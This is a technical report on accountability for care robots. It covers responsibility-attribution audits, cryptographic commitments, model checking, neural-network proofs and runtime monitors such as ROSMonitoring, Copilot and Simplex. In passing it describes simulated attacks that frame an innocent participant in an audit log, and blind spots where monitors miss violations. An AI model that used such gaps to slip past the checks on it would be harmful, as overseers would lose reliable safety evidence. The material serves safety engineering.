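Suppose two planning programs each tell a robot to speed up, and either command alone would have caused a collision. Removing only one command would not prevent the collision, so X contains both, W is empty, and each planner scores 1/2. A missing message, such as a stop command that a supervisor program had a duty to send, can also count as a cause. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the events without it to confirm that the outcome changes. It finds a participant culpable only if that participant also broke a duty registered beforehand.

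Du and Chen claim that this gives "evidence that would survive a hostile audience". Their tests support this claim best for forgery. Forged messages had no effect on the verdict when the record was signed. Without the signatures and seals, the same forgeries made an innocent participant look responsible in all 450 trials. Deleting messages made the scores less certain, but Audita flagged every deletion and always reported a range that included the correct score.

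They also simulated attackers who had valid keys and misbehaved during the incident itself. In all 600 incidents, the attackers made a rule-following participant a real cause of the harm, for example by programming a dangerous command to follow whenever that participant sent an ordinary message. Audita never found that participant culpable. Du and Chen derived these attacks from their own theory, so the result is little evidence of how Audita would handle attacks they didn't think of.

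The evidence that Audita assigns responsibility correctly is weaker, because the correct answers in its test came from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. On simulated factory accidents, it made no errors across five types of incident, while language models acting as judges had average errors of 0.30 to 0.34. It also assigned no blame in 300 accidents without a culprit, where the language models always named someone. A separate program calculated the correct answers, so the test is a good check for programming mistakes, but it can't show that the definition matches what a court or an investigator would conclude.

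Du and Chen based their incident types on 42 public records of robot accidents. They acknowledge that none of those records contains a case like the two planners, where either of two causes would have been enough on its own. That case comes from legal and philosophical writing.

In another test, teams of language models solved school mathematics problems, and Audita identified which team members were responsible for wrong answers. Its error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge. Part of this gap arises because the judge had to blame only one member, while nearly all the failures involved more than one. Shapley values, an older method that also divides responsibility, had an error of 0.223. With the smallest language model, however, their error was 0.041, lower than Audita's 0.111.

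Audita's advantage disappears when nobody can rerun the events. On 184 existing logs of AI teams, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, while the judges did so 41.3% to 51.1% of the time. Many robot accidents would be closer to this case because they are hard to replay exactly. The calculation time also grows quickly, from about 1 second with 8 interacting messages to 62 seconds with 14. If it keeps doubling with each added message, 20 messages would take over an hour.

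Two of the system's assumptions are difficult to meet with real robots. It assumes that participants influence each other only through recorded messages, but one robot can affect another by blocking its way. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita missed some of the responsibility, though it didn't blame anyone wrongly. The system also relies on the list of duties. Changing the list while keeping the facts the same reversed findings of culpability in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the list has a large influence on who gets blamed. Du and Chen reasonably present Audita's findings as an input to human and legal judgment. They haven't tried the system on physical robots.

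### A genuine record of a false reading

Du and Chen report no tests that include a false sensor reading, but they prove a related limit. If participants can make honest mistakes, an auditor who has only the record cannot both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm. To do both, the auditor would need to know the right answer.

In the earlier example, a damaged sensor leads Rose's robot to record "no person detected" while she is lying in front of it. The hash is correct, the chain is unbroken and the signature is valid. A regulator holds a matching copy, and the security chip confirms that the robot was running the approved software. These checks prove that the robot made this entry and that nobody changed it afterwards. A court that took "verified" to mean "true" would wrongly conclude that Rose wasn't there.

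Other data in the log, such as error reports from the sensor or a conflicting reading from another one, might raise doubts. If every sensor had the same damage, the readings could agree and still be wrong. Investigators would then need evidence from outside the log, such as the neighbour's account of where she found Rose and a laboratory test of the sensor.

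## What can be proved about a robot before it is used

A log exists only once a robot has done something, so a safety certifier relies on verification to decide whether a robot like Rose's may enter anyone's home.

### Is verification a form of transparency?

A certificate that reads "the fall alarm meets its requirement" may reassure Rose's family, but it doesn't show what the requirement was or whether the testers ever switched off the hub, so the family has to trust the certifier instead of the manufacturer. The IEEE's definition of transparency requires information relevant to the causes of a robot's behaviour, and a bare certificate contains none.

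A proof or test is much more informative if an outsider can repeat it. To do so, the outsider needs the exact requirement, a description of the robot and the assumptions behind the check. These are useful even to somebody who never repeats the check. For instance, a reader of the thirty-second rule could have questioned the words "while the hub is online" before the robot reached Rose.

Winfield and colleagues apply the draft IEEE standard to two invented products. One is a talking teddy bear certified under the European safety standard for electric toys. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because its maker also gives them descriptions of the system and of how it was validated. The certificate is relevant to one of the bear's hazards, an overheating battery, but hardly relevant to another, that a child may come to believe the bear cares for them. The other product is the hospital cleaning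 robot mentioned earlier. Its maker aims for level 3 and so must also supply a simulation of the robot, which a certifier could use to try out situations the maker never considered.

### Proving compliance without showing everything

Full disclosure would reveal a manufacturer's trade secrets and, for Rose's robot, pictures of her home. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. The paper is about official and commercial decisions, such as visas, tax audits and loans, but its reasons apply to robots too. Even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. If a system learns, its code may contain only the learning method and not the rule it learned. Somebody who reads a published rule still can't tell whether the system followed it in a particular case.

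Their alternative starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. An organisation publishes a short code calculated from a file, much like the hash that a recorder sends to an outsider, and can reveal the file for checking later. The manufacturer of Rose's robot could make three commitments for each decision:

A = the software, including the trained model
B = the sensor readings the robot received
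C = the command it produced

A zero-knowledge proof would let the manufacturer show that A applied to B gives C without revealing any of them. If the certifier had published the commitment for the approved software, Rose's family could confirm that this software produced the command, without strangers seeing the pictures of her flat. A court could still order the manufacturer to reveal A, B and C.

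The robot would have to make the commitments at the time, but each takes up only 128 or 256 bytes. The manufacturer could put off the proof, which requires the most computation, until somebody asked for it. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be inefficient for some applications, and they would probably be inefficient for a large neural network.

This is only partial transparency, because the family could check a fact for themselves but would not learn why the robot went to the kitchen. The technique establishes what Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity", meaning that the same announced rules apply in every case. They stress that the rules may still be bad. The technique can also prove a single feature of a secret rule, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A robot's manufacturer might similarly prove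 that the navigation software never uses sound recordings, while keeping the software secret.

### Searching a model for a missed call

Suppose that testers lay a dummy on the floor 300 times and the robot calls for help every time. If the trials are independent, a robot that fails in 1% of cases would still pass them all about one time in twenty:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only under the conditions they tried. If the hub was online throughout, they have learned nothing about what happens when the connection is lost.

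Model checking instead covers every case in a model of the robot. Engineers first write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. "Whenever the robot believes the person has fallen, it eventually calls for help" becomes

□(B fallen → ◇ call)

Here □ means "at every moment", B fallen means "the robot believes the person has fallen", the arrow means "if … then", and ◇ means "now or later".

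The engineers then describe the robot as a set of states and list which states can follow each one. A very small model of Rose's robot might look like this:

| State | Believes she has fallen? | Hub | Activity | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Online | Normal duties | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | No | Offline | Normal duties | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | Yes | Online | Starting a call | 4, 5 |
| 4 | Yes | Offline | Waiting for the hub | 3, 4 |
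| 5 | Yes | Online | Call placed | 1 |

The model checker starts at state 1 and follows every possible move. A delay, however long, can't break a rule that only says "eventually", so the program searches for a loop in which the robot believes Rose has fallen but never calls. It soon finds one:

1 → 2 → 4 → 4 → 4 → …

The hub fails, the robot detects a fall, and then it waits forever for the connection. A sequence of events like this is called a counterexample. It gives engineers the exact steps that lead to the failure, which a failed test often doesn't.

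The engineers might reply that no hub stays offline forever, and add the assumption that the connection always returns at some point. The model checker then finds a different path:

1 → 3 → 4 → 3 → 4 → …

Now the hub keeps coming back, but each time it drops out again before the call goes through. The connection in Rose's flat behaved much like this.

The engineers could repair the design by adding a sixth state, in which the robot calls over a mobile network, and making it the only state that can follow state 4. Every path from state 3 or 4 would then reach a call within two moves, so the requirement would hold throughout the model. Anyone who read the model would see that the alarm now depended on the mobile network.

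The requirement is still weak, because a call placed a week later would satisfy it. A stricter version sets a limit of 30 seconds:

□(B fallen → ◇≤30 call)

To check this version, the engineers would have to include time in the model, which would make it larger. Size is the main practical limit on model checking. Each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 20 such facts can produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states.

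### Checking the program that makes the choices

A state model that engineers draw by hand may not match the robot's software. The computer scientists Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster developed an approach that reduces this risk for high-level decisions. They put those decisions in a separate program, called an agent, with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). The "why" button described earlier explains the actions of such programs. Conventional control software still handles steering and balance, and engineers test that part in the usual ways.

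The model checker works on the agent's own program, so nobody has to predict how people or hubs will behave. Whenever the agent requests outside information, the checker supplies one possible answer and lets the program continue. It then goes back and supplies another, until it has tried every combination. If the only inputs to Rose's robot were whether she had fallen and whether the hub was online, there would be four combinations to try at each request.

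Bremner, Dennis and colleagues compare this to exhaustive testing in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They accept that nobody can prove that a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they write that engineers can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". The proof covers what the robot chooses, given what it believes.

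The approach works best if designers know in advance what kinds of decision the robot will face. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* says more generally that explicit rules suit limited domains and have the advantage that people can examine and verify them before the system is used.

### A robot that steps into a person's path

Bremner and colleagues tried the method on a real robot, and they describe the result as the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. They used the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction as the robot's ethical rules. A robot must keep humans from harm, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and well known, but acknowledge that the laws have shortcomings.

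The controller has an extra "ethical layer" between the software that proposes tasks and the software that carries them out. About once a second, the layer simulates each proposed task and measures, among other things, how close the person and the robot would come to danger. If every task would leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could step into the person's path. A short agent program then compares the options, law by law, and picks the best.

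In the tests, two small NAO humanoids walked around an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. One played the human and walked at about 2 centimetres a second. The other had the ethical layer and walked twice as fast. The researchers designated one object in the arena dangerous and another safe.

| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous object, and the "human" stood still | Went to the safe object instead |
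| The "human" ordered it to the dangerous object | Went to the dangerous object |
| The "human" walked towards the dangerous object | Blocked the way, then went to the safe object |
| The same, but the "human" had also ordered the robot to the dangerous object | Blocked the way, then obeyed the order |
| The "human" walked towards the dangerous object, and a new rule favoured arriving early at the meeting point | Blocked the way at a point closer to the danger |

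The robot behaved as the laws required each time. Bremner and colleagues report one trial per situation, which they describe as representative of several. Four cameras around the arena tracked reflective markers on both robots, so the ethical robot had much better information about positions than a care robot would have in a cluttered flat.

They automatically translated the decision program into a form their model checker could run, and expressed each law in temporal logic. With two options to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each law took under a minute to check. With three options, the model grew so large that they stopped the run after a week. They then added assumptions about consistency, for example that if option 1 is safer than option 2, and option 2 is safer than option 3, then option 1 is safer than option 3. This reduced the model to 1,708,076 states, and each law took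 between 64 and 76 hours to check.

The assumptions were also needed for the checker to prove that the robot always chooses something. Without them, it quickly found a case in which the robot chose nothing, because the comparisons went round in a circle and no option was best. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that the comparisons are consistent as long as distances in the real world behave in the ordinary way. That seems safe for positions in an arena, but it would be harder to defend for Rose's dignity or privacy, which have no agreed scale.

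The robot tests reveal two gaps in the proof. One is that the model checker covered at most three options, while the robot in the rescue tests compared five (the two objects and three meeting points). Bremner and colleagues consider three enough. The laws compare options in pairs, so the result probably extends to five, but the checker didn't establish this.

The other gap concerns the distance at which something counts as dangerous, which was 1.5 metres in the first four tests and 1 metre in the last. The model checker never calculated a distance. It tried every possible outcome of each comparison, so the proof would be equally valid with a limit of 10 centimetres. A certifier would have to ask about the limit separately.

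### What a valid proof can miss

The most serious objection for Rose's robot is that its beliefs may be false. It had no record of her fall, so it presumably never believed that she had fallen. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true when its "if" part is false. The robot would therefore have satisfied □(B fallen → ◇ call) on the day it left her on the floor.

Engineers can respond by adding a requirement for perception:

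□(fallen → ◇ B fallen)
□(B fallen → ◇ call)

Together these imply □(fallen → ◇ call), which is what the family wanted. A model checker can verify the second line. Engineers usually have to test the first with people or dummies, which gives a success rate rather than a proof. If the robot detects 95% of falls, proving the second line can't raise the overall success rate above 95%. Separating the two lines is still useful because investigators who trust the proof can concentrate on the sensors.

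A proof can also fail to apply because the model differs from the machine. In Bremner and colleagues' third and fourth tests, the ethical robot's simulation predicted walking times inaccurately, so the robot met the other one from the side instead of on its path. It still succeeded because it kept replanning. They also cite earlier work on a related robot, in which a model of a five-by-five grid gave very different probabilities from the experiments. Researchers had rewritten that robot's decision software by hand for the proof, so Bremner and colleagues automated the translation. Their proof still applies to a Java version of a Python program, and for full assurance they recommend a checker that works on the Python directly.

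Language models can now write such models in minutes, which makes the mismatch easier to overlook. In *The proof is in the spec*, published on a formal verification company's website, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how researchers asked Claude to model part of Etcd, a widely used data store. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

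Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. This catches some errors with little effort, but it doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. Logs from robots already in use would be a good source of inputs, since they contain situations that engineers might not think of.

Finally, the requirement itself may be incomplete, unlawful or bad policy, as Kroll and colleagues warn. Tolmach and Klaus show how a flawed requirement can go unnoticed. In their example, a program that translates mathematics into formal logic received the false statement "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The program added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part can never be true, and the false statement becomes provable. A fall alarm that never detects a fall satisfies its requirement in the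 same way.

The best protection is to let other people read the requirement. Bremner and colleagues' paper illustrates this by accident. They write "task 1 ≺ task 2" to mean that task 1 is the better one, with a small label showing in what respect. In simplified form, their printed formula for Asimov's First Law is

□(B current task is task 1 → not (task 1 ≺ task 2 for the human's safety))

Read literally, this formula requires that the robot's chosen task is never the safer one for the human, which is the opposite of their explanation in words. This is probably a slip in the notation, but a reader can notice it only because they published the formula. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) also deposited the verification files in the University of Liverpool's data catalogue, under the same title as the paper. An outsider can use them to see which formula the model checker actually received,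 which would not be possible with a certificate.

### Proofs about learned policies

A model checker can work through an agent program's short list of beliefs and rules. Researchers need other methods for a learned policy because it contains only numbers, and these methods usually calculate limits on what the policy's network can output.

Take a tiny network that decides whether Rose has fallen from one measurement, x, the height of her head above the floor in metres:

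a = max(0, 2 − 2x)
b = max(0, 1 − x)
s = a − b − 0.45

The robot raises the alarm if s is above 0. Engineers want to prove that it does so for every x between 0.2 and 0.4. In that range, a lies between 1.2 and 1.6, and b lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Combining the lowest a with the highest b gives

s ≥ 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.45 = −0.05

This doesn't prove the requirement, although the network does in fact meet it. The calculation is too pessimistic, because a is lowest when x is 0.4 and b is highest when x is 0.2, and x can't be both. The solution is to split the range at 0.3 and repeat the calculation for each half:

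x from 0.2 to 0.3: s ≥ 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.15
x from 0.3 to 0.4: s ≥ 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.05

Both limits are above 0, so the proof is complete. It covers infinitely many values of x, which no number of tests could do.

This network needed one split, but a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and a vision-language-action model has billions of adjustable numbers. Verification programs choose their splits carefully, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. The method has therefore worked best on small networks, such as aircraft collision-avoidance networks that take only five measurements as input. For networks that classify images, a typical proof shows that very small changes to the pixels of one particular image can't change the network's answer.

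Faster computers and better methods can extend these limits, but the requirement itself is also hard to define. "Rose is on the floor" was a range of heights for the tiny network, but for a network that uses a camera it is a set of images showing every position she could lie in, in any light, under a blanket or half behind the sofa. Nobody knows how to define that set precisely, so nobody can state, let alone prove, that the network recognises all of it. A proof about tiny changes to one picture of a fallen person is valuable against sensor noise, but it doesn't show that the network will recognise the next person who falls.

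Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 that verifying machine learning systems was still a research topic, and that the standard's higher levels for certifiers might require techniques nobody had yet developed. They argue that makers should assess learning robots anyway, because a low grade at least makes the gap public.

Engineers can also prove properties of the software around the network. Bremner and colleagues' ethical layer is separate from the rest of the controller, so engineers can verify it independently. They also describe an earlier design in which planning or learning software proposes actions in unexpected situations and a verified agent chooses among them. Its developers verified only a hypothetical system. In Rose's flat, a learned policy could propose "continue to the kitchen" and "go to the bedroom", and a small verified program could choose between them. The guarantee would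 cover the choice, but not the quality of the proposals or the predictions about their results. A program can also check the policy's commands while the robot is running.

### The falling cost of proof

For conventional software, the main obstacle to proof has been the work involved. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Experts spent years proving that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

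*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work began with existing tests that feed random data to a program to see whether it crashes. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to a set size causes a crash. It also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed and prepared fixes.

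The proofs are about the compiled programs, which are the instructions that a processor carries out. This removes one possible mismatch between model and machine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only to 239 specified starting points in the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of one type of processor and operating system.

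OpenNET also gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for each program. No certifier could read that much, but Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, separately verified program called the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. An outsider can therefore run the checker without having to trust Claude or Anthropic, and concentrate on the statement of what has been proved. That statement needs attention because people use "formally verified" to mean very different things and, as Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, systems with that label can still have bugs.

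These proofs are not about robots, but robots contain much ordinary software that unpacks messages, reads files and decodes images. If a damaged message from the hub could crash such a program, it could also silence the fall alarm. Proofs that take little work could rule out such crashes, and could be repeated after every update. Kroll and colleagues describe programs that come with their own proof, which the user's computer checks just before running them. A care robot could refuse any update that failed this check.

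For an agent like Bremner and colleagues', easier proof could cover five options instead of three, or include the distances that their model checker left out. It would help Rose less. The software in her robot may never have crashed, and somebody would have had to include a hub failure in the model to find the weakness in its design.

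## How a robot's behaviour is checked while it runs and afterwards

A proof completed before a robot goes into use covers only the situations in the engineers' model, and Rose's flat will produce others. A runtime monitor is a program that checks what the robot does against a requirement while the robot is running. *ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) explains that a monitor can handle larger systems than model checking can, because it doesn't have to search every state the robot could reach. It also works on software whose internal workings nobody can inspect. But its verdict applies only to the run it has observed.

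### Turning a requirement into a monitor

Take the rule that Rose's robot must call for help within 30 seconds of detecting a fall. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how a program can turn a temporal logic formula into a small machine that reads events one at a time and outputs a verdict after each. For this rule, the machine needs three states:

- **Idle**: there is no fall that the robot still has to report.
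- **Waiting**: the robot has detected a fall but hasn't called yet, and a timer is running.
- **Violated**: the timer has passed 30 seconds. The machine never leaves this state.

Suppose the robot had detected Rose's fall while the hub connection was coming and going. The monitor would have processed the events like this:

| Time | Event | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30:00 | Fall detected | Waiting, 0 seconds | Not yet known |
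| 10:30:04 | Hub offline | Waiting, 4 seconds | Not yet known |
| 10:30:21 | Hub online | Waiting, 21 seconds | Not yet known |
| 10:30:25 | Hub offline | Waiting, 25 seconds | Not yet known |
| 10:30:31 | Clock tick | Violated | Violated |

The last event comes from a clock, because the robot doesn't send a message when it fails to call. A monitor that ran only when a message arrived would stay in the waiting state forever if the robot's software froze.

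### Why a monitor needs three verdicts

*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor's verdicts in terms of every way the events so far could continue. The requirement is satisfied if it holds in all of these continuations and violated if it fails in all of them, so no later event can change either verdict. Otherwise, the verdict is "not yet known".

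Under this definition, a monitor can never find the requirement "help is eventually called" violated. However long Rose has been on the floor, the robot could still call in the next second, so at least one continuation satisfies the requirement. If the requirement sets a limit of 30 seconds, a violation is certain as soon as that time has passed without a call.

A requirement that covers every fall has a different problem. The monitor can never find it satisfied, because Rose might fall again tomorrow.

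| Requirement | Can a monitor find it satisfied? | Can a monitor find it violated? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot eventually calls | Yes, when it calls | Never |
| The robot calls within 30 seconds | Yes, when it calls in time | Yes, after 30 seconds |
| After every fall, the robot eventually calls | Never | Never |
| After every fall, the robot calls within 30 seconds | Never | Yes, 30 seconds after a fall with no call |

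A monitor for the third requirement would output "not yet known" for as long as the robot existed. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must reach its destination and leave it again infinitely often. Model checking can handle such requirements because it searches a model for endless loops, but a monitor has only a finite list of events.

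Adding a deadline is the simplest solution, but there are others. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor that also has a model of the system, so it can ignore continuations that the system could never produce. If, according to the model, a robot with a flat battery can neither call for help nor recharge itself, the monitor can report that "help is eventually called" is violated when the battery dies. That verdict is only as reliable as the model. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the verdicts with a prediction and a confidence score. The prediction is certain to become correct at some point, and the confidence then grows without limit, but a deadline is still better when somebody is lying on the floor and needs help.

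A monitor may also not receive all the information it needs. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds further verdicts for this case, including "undefined", which means that no continuation of the run could settle the question. If damaged sensors can't show whether Rose is on the floor, "undefined" is a more accurate verdict on her robot than "no violation".

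### Measuring how close the robot came

A verdict of "satisfied" is the same whether a robot passed two metres from somebody or almost touched them. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, also gives a margin, called robustness. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, and its log contains the distances 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.6 metres. The margin is the smallest difference between a measured distance and the limit:

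margin = min(0.9 − 0.5, 0.7 − 0.5, 0.55 − 0.5, 0.6 − 0.5)
= min(0.4, 0.2, 0.05, 0.1)
= 0.05 metres

The robot kept to the rule by 5 centimetres. If the third distance had been 0.45, the margin would have been −0.05, and a negative margin means a violation. For a requirement that something happen at least once, the calculation takes the largest difference instead of the smallest. *RTAMT* (2025) presents monitors that calculate robustness while a robot is running, so engineers can set a warning to trigger before the margin reaches zero.

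The margin covers only the moments when the robot measured the distance. Between two samples, d₁ and d₂, the robot could have moved closer and then backed away. If the distance can change by at most v metres per second and the samples are Δt seconds apart, the closest the robot could have come is

(d₁ + d₂ − v × Δt) ÷ 2

Suppose v is 0.5 metres per second and the log has one sample every 2 seconds, the interval that the draft standard for robot recorders suggests for short-range sensors. Between the last two samples, the distance could have fallen to

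(0.55 + 0.6 − 0.5 × 2) ÷ 2 = 0.075 metres

The robot could have come within 8 centimetres of the person, and the check would still have given a safe margin of 5 centimetres. To rule out a violation between these two samples, the robot would have had to measure at least every 0.3 seconds. If the person was also moving, the distance could have changed faster, and the robot would have had to measure even more often.

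### Running the check on a stored log

Investigators can run the same monitor on a log after an incident, and Ferrando and colleagues designed their tool for both uses. For later checking, the tool stores the messages in a standard text format during the run. The program that would have checked each message as it arrived then reads them from the file. This combines traceability with verification, because the log supplies the events and the specification supplies a precise requirement to check them against.

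For Rose's robot, a check of the 30-second rule would find no violation, because the log contains no detected fall. But if investigators insert "Rose falls" at 10:30:00, based on other evidence of when she fell, and check the requirement that every real fall leads to a call, the monitor finds a violation at 10:30:31. Together, the results show that the robot followed its rule for detected falls but did not respond to a real fall as required, so investigators should look at how it detects falls.

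Investigators can also check the robot's behaviour against requirements written after the accident, such as a rule that the robot must alert a maintenance engineer if its connection fails more than three times in an hour. The connection had been failing on and off for 24 hours, so this check could show how long before the fall such a rule would have triggered an alert. Since the designers never gave the robot that rule, a violation would be evidence of a failure of validation rather than a malfunction.

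Engineers can use a stored log to check a robot's past behaviour only if the log contains the right data, in the right order and at short enough intervals. Checks on a live robot have the same requirements, but engineers can add a missing measurement while the robot is still running, and they cannot add one to an old log.

### ROSMonitoring

Several tools apply these ideas, and they differ in what they observe and in what happens when a check fails. ROSMonitoring works with robots that use ROS, the family of message-passing software that includes ROS 2. It can listen to messages passively or intercept them. To intercept messages, it disconnects the sender from the receiver by renaming the topic on one side, then places the monitor between them. The monitor sends each message to a separate program that holds the specification, and passes the message on only if that program finds no error.

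Ferrando and colleagues tested a runtime monitor on a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. Their specification limited the speed to 10 for turns and 15 for driving forwards or backwards, and the monitor discarded any faster command before it reached the wheels. Discarding a command isn't always safe, because the robot may then continue with whatever it was doing before.

They also measured how much the monitors slow a system down, using ten components that each published on their own topic. At a total of 1,000 messages a second, about the rate that White and colleagues reported for a small research robot, the slowdown was practically zero. At 5,000 messages a second, a single monitor made the system almost four times slower, an overhead of about 270%. Using ten monitors, one for each topic, reduced this to about 9%. At 10,000 messages a second, the monitors could not keep up even when the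 work was divided among them. The monitors checked a very simple requirement that was always satisfied, so more complicated requirements could slow the system more.

Messages can also reach a monitor in the wrong order. If "call placed" arrives before "fall detected", a monitor for the 30-second rule will wait for a call the robot has already made. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) extends the tool to ordered topics, and also to services, which the first version couldn't monitor.

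### Copilot and R2U2

A monitor is a program and can contain mistakes. NASA's Copilot, which researchers use on experimental drones and rovers, addresses this by generating the monitor from a short specification. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21. The specification can refer only to a fixed number of past values, so the monitor's memory use never grows. For the thermostat, Copilot produces a few lines of C code with room for five readings.

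Scott and colleagues then built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code raises the same alarms as the specification for every possible input. While testing it, they found several errors in Copilot. For example, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, but the specification language defines it as 0. They have since used the tool on monitors for drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify the flights, the team supplied the proofs and tests showing that the monitors used a limited amount of time and memory.

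The proof still relies on the compiler that turns the C code into machine instructions. It also doesn't show that the specification is right, which Scott and colleagues treat separately as validation. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) covers the step before the specification, turning written requirements into Copilot monitors for ROS 2 robots.

R2U2 checks requirements with time limits, including ones about the future such as "a call within 30 seconds". According to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), engineers have integrated both R2U2 and Copilot into aircraft, and R2U2 can run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can configure for a particular task. A monitor on its own chip doesn't take processor time from the robot's software, which matters because a small delay can change a robot's behaviour.

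### ModelPlex and Simplex

As the previous section described, a proof can fail to apply because the model differs from the machine. ModelPlex uses the model from a proof to generate verified monitors. During the run, these check whether the surroundings behave consistently with the model's assumptions and whether the model allows the controller's decisions. As long as both checks succeed, the proof applies to what the robot is doing.

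Suppose engineers have proved that a robot never hits a person standing still, assuming that its brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. The robot needs v² ÷ 2b metres to stop from speed v with braking b, so it needs 12.5 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second. It needs 25 centimetres on a wet floor that halves the braking. A monitor that checks only the controller would find no fault, because the robot brakes when it should. A monitor that checks the surroundings would detect that the robot is slowing down less than the engineers assumed, and that the proof therefore no longer applies.

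Detecting a problem is useful only if the robot can then respond safely. In the Simplex design, a robot has a complex main controller, which may be a learned policy, and a simpler backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches control to the backup before the robot reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe.

For the robot that must stay 0.5 metres from people, this means acting before the limit. It needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, and if the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 5 centimetres before the next check. The monitor must therefore switch no later than

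0.5 + 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.675 metres

In the recorded example, the backup would have started to brake soon after the distance fell to 0.7 metres. A monitor that waited for the distance to fall below 0.5 metres could only have reported the violation. The guarantee depends on the person standing still, the braking being as strong as assumed, the distance measurements being correct and a safe action being available. Stopping is usually safe when a robot is about to bump into somebody, but it does not help Rose if she is lying on the floor. In that case, the backup would need to place a call over another network.

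| Design | What it observes | What it guarantees | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSMonitoring | Messages between components | It can block messages that break the specification | Almost none at 1,000 messages a second; about 270% at 5,000 with one monitor |
| Copilot | Sensor values and other data, step by step | The generated code matches the specification, if the proof succeeds | A fixed amount of memory |
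| R2U2 | Signals checked against rules with time limits | A verdict on each rule | Can run on a separate chip |
| ModelPlex | The surroundings and the controller's decisions | The earlier proof applies while the checks succeed | Extra checks during the run |
| Simplex | Whether the backup can still keep the robot safe | Safety, if the switch comes in time and the backup's assumptions hold | A second controller that is always ready |

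### Monitors for learned policies

A distance limit is easy to write down, but nobody can define "folding the rope correctly" in terms of camera pixels. Monitors for learned policies therefore usually compare the current run with successful ones. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the general form. The monitor calculates a score s from everything the robot has observed and done up to time t, and raises an alarm at the first moment when

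s(observations and actions up to t) > δ

Here δ is a threshold. Lowering it catches more failures but also raises more false alarms in runs that would have succeeded.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. They take a network with random settings and train a second network to copy its outputs on successful runs, so the outputs match on familiar scenes and differ on strange ones. The other score measures how uncertain the policy is. They draw many possible movements for the same observation and check whether these form a few clear groups or are scattered without a pattern. Movements can differ widely without being a warning sign, because a robot may have two equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The monitor raises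 an alarm only if both scores stay high for a short time, since a robot can often cope with a strange scene.

They tested the failure detector on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. With one way of setting the threshold, it caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, it caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs, and the alarms came later. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, the stricter threshold caught 98% of failures but flagged 82% of successful runs.

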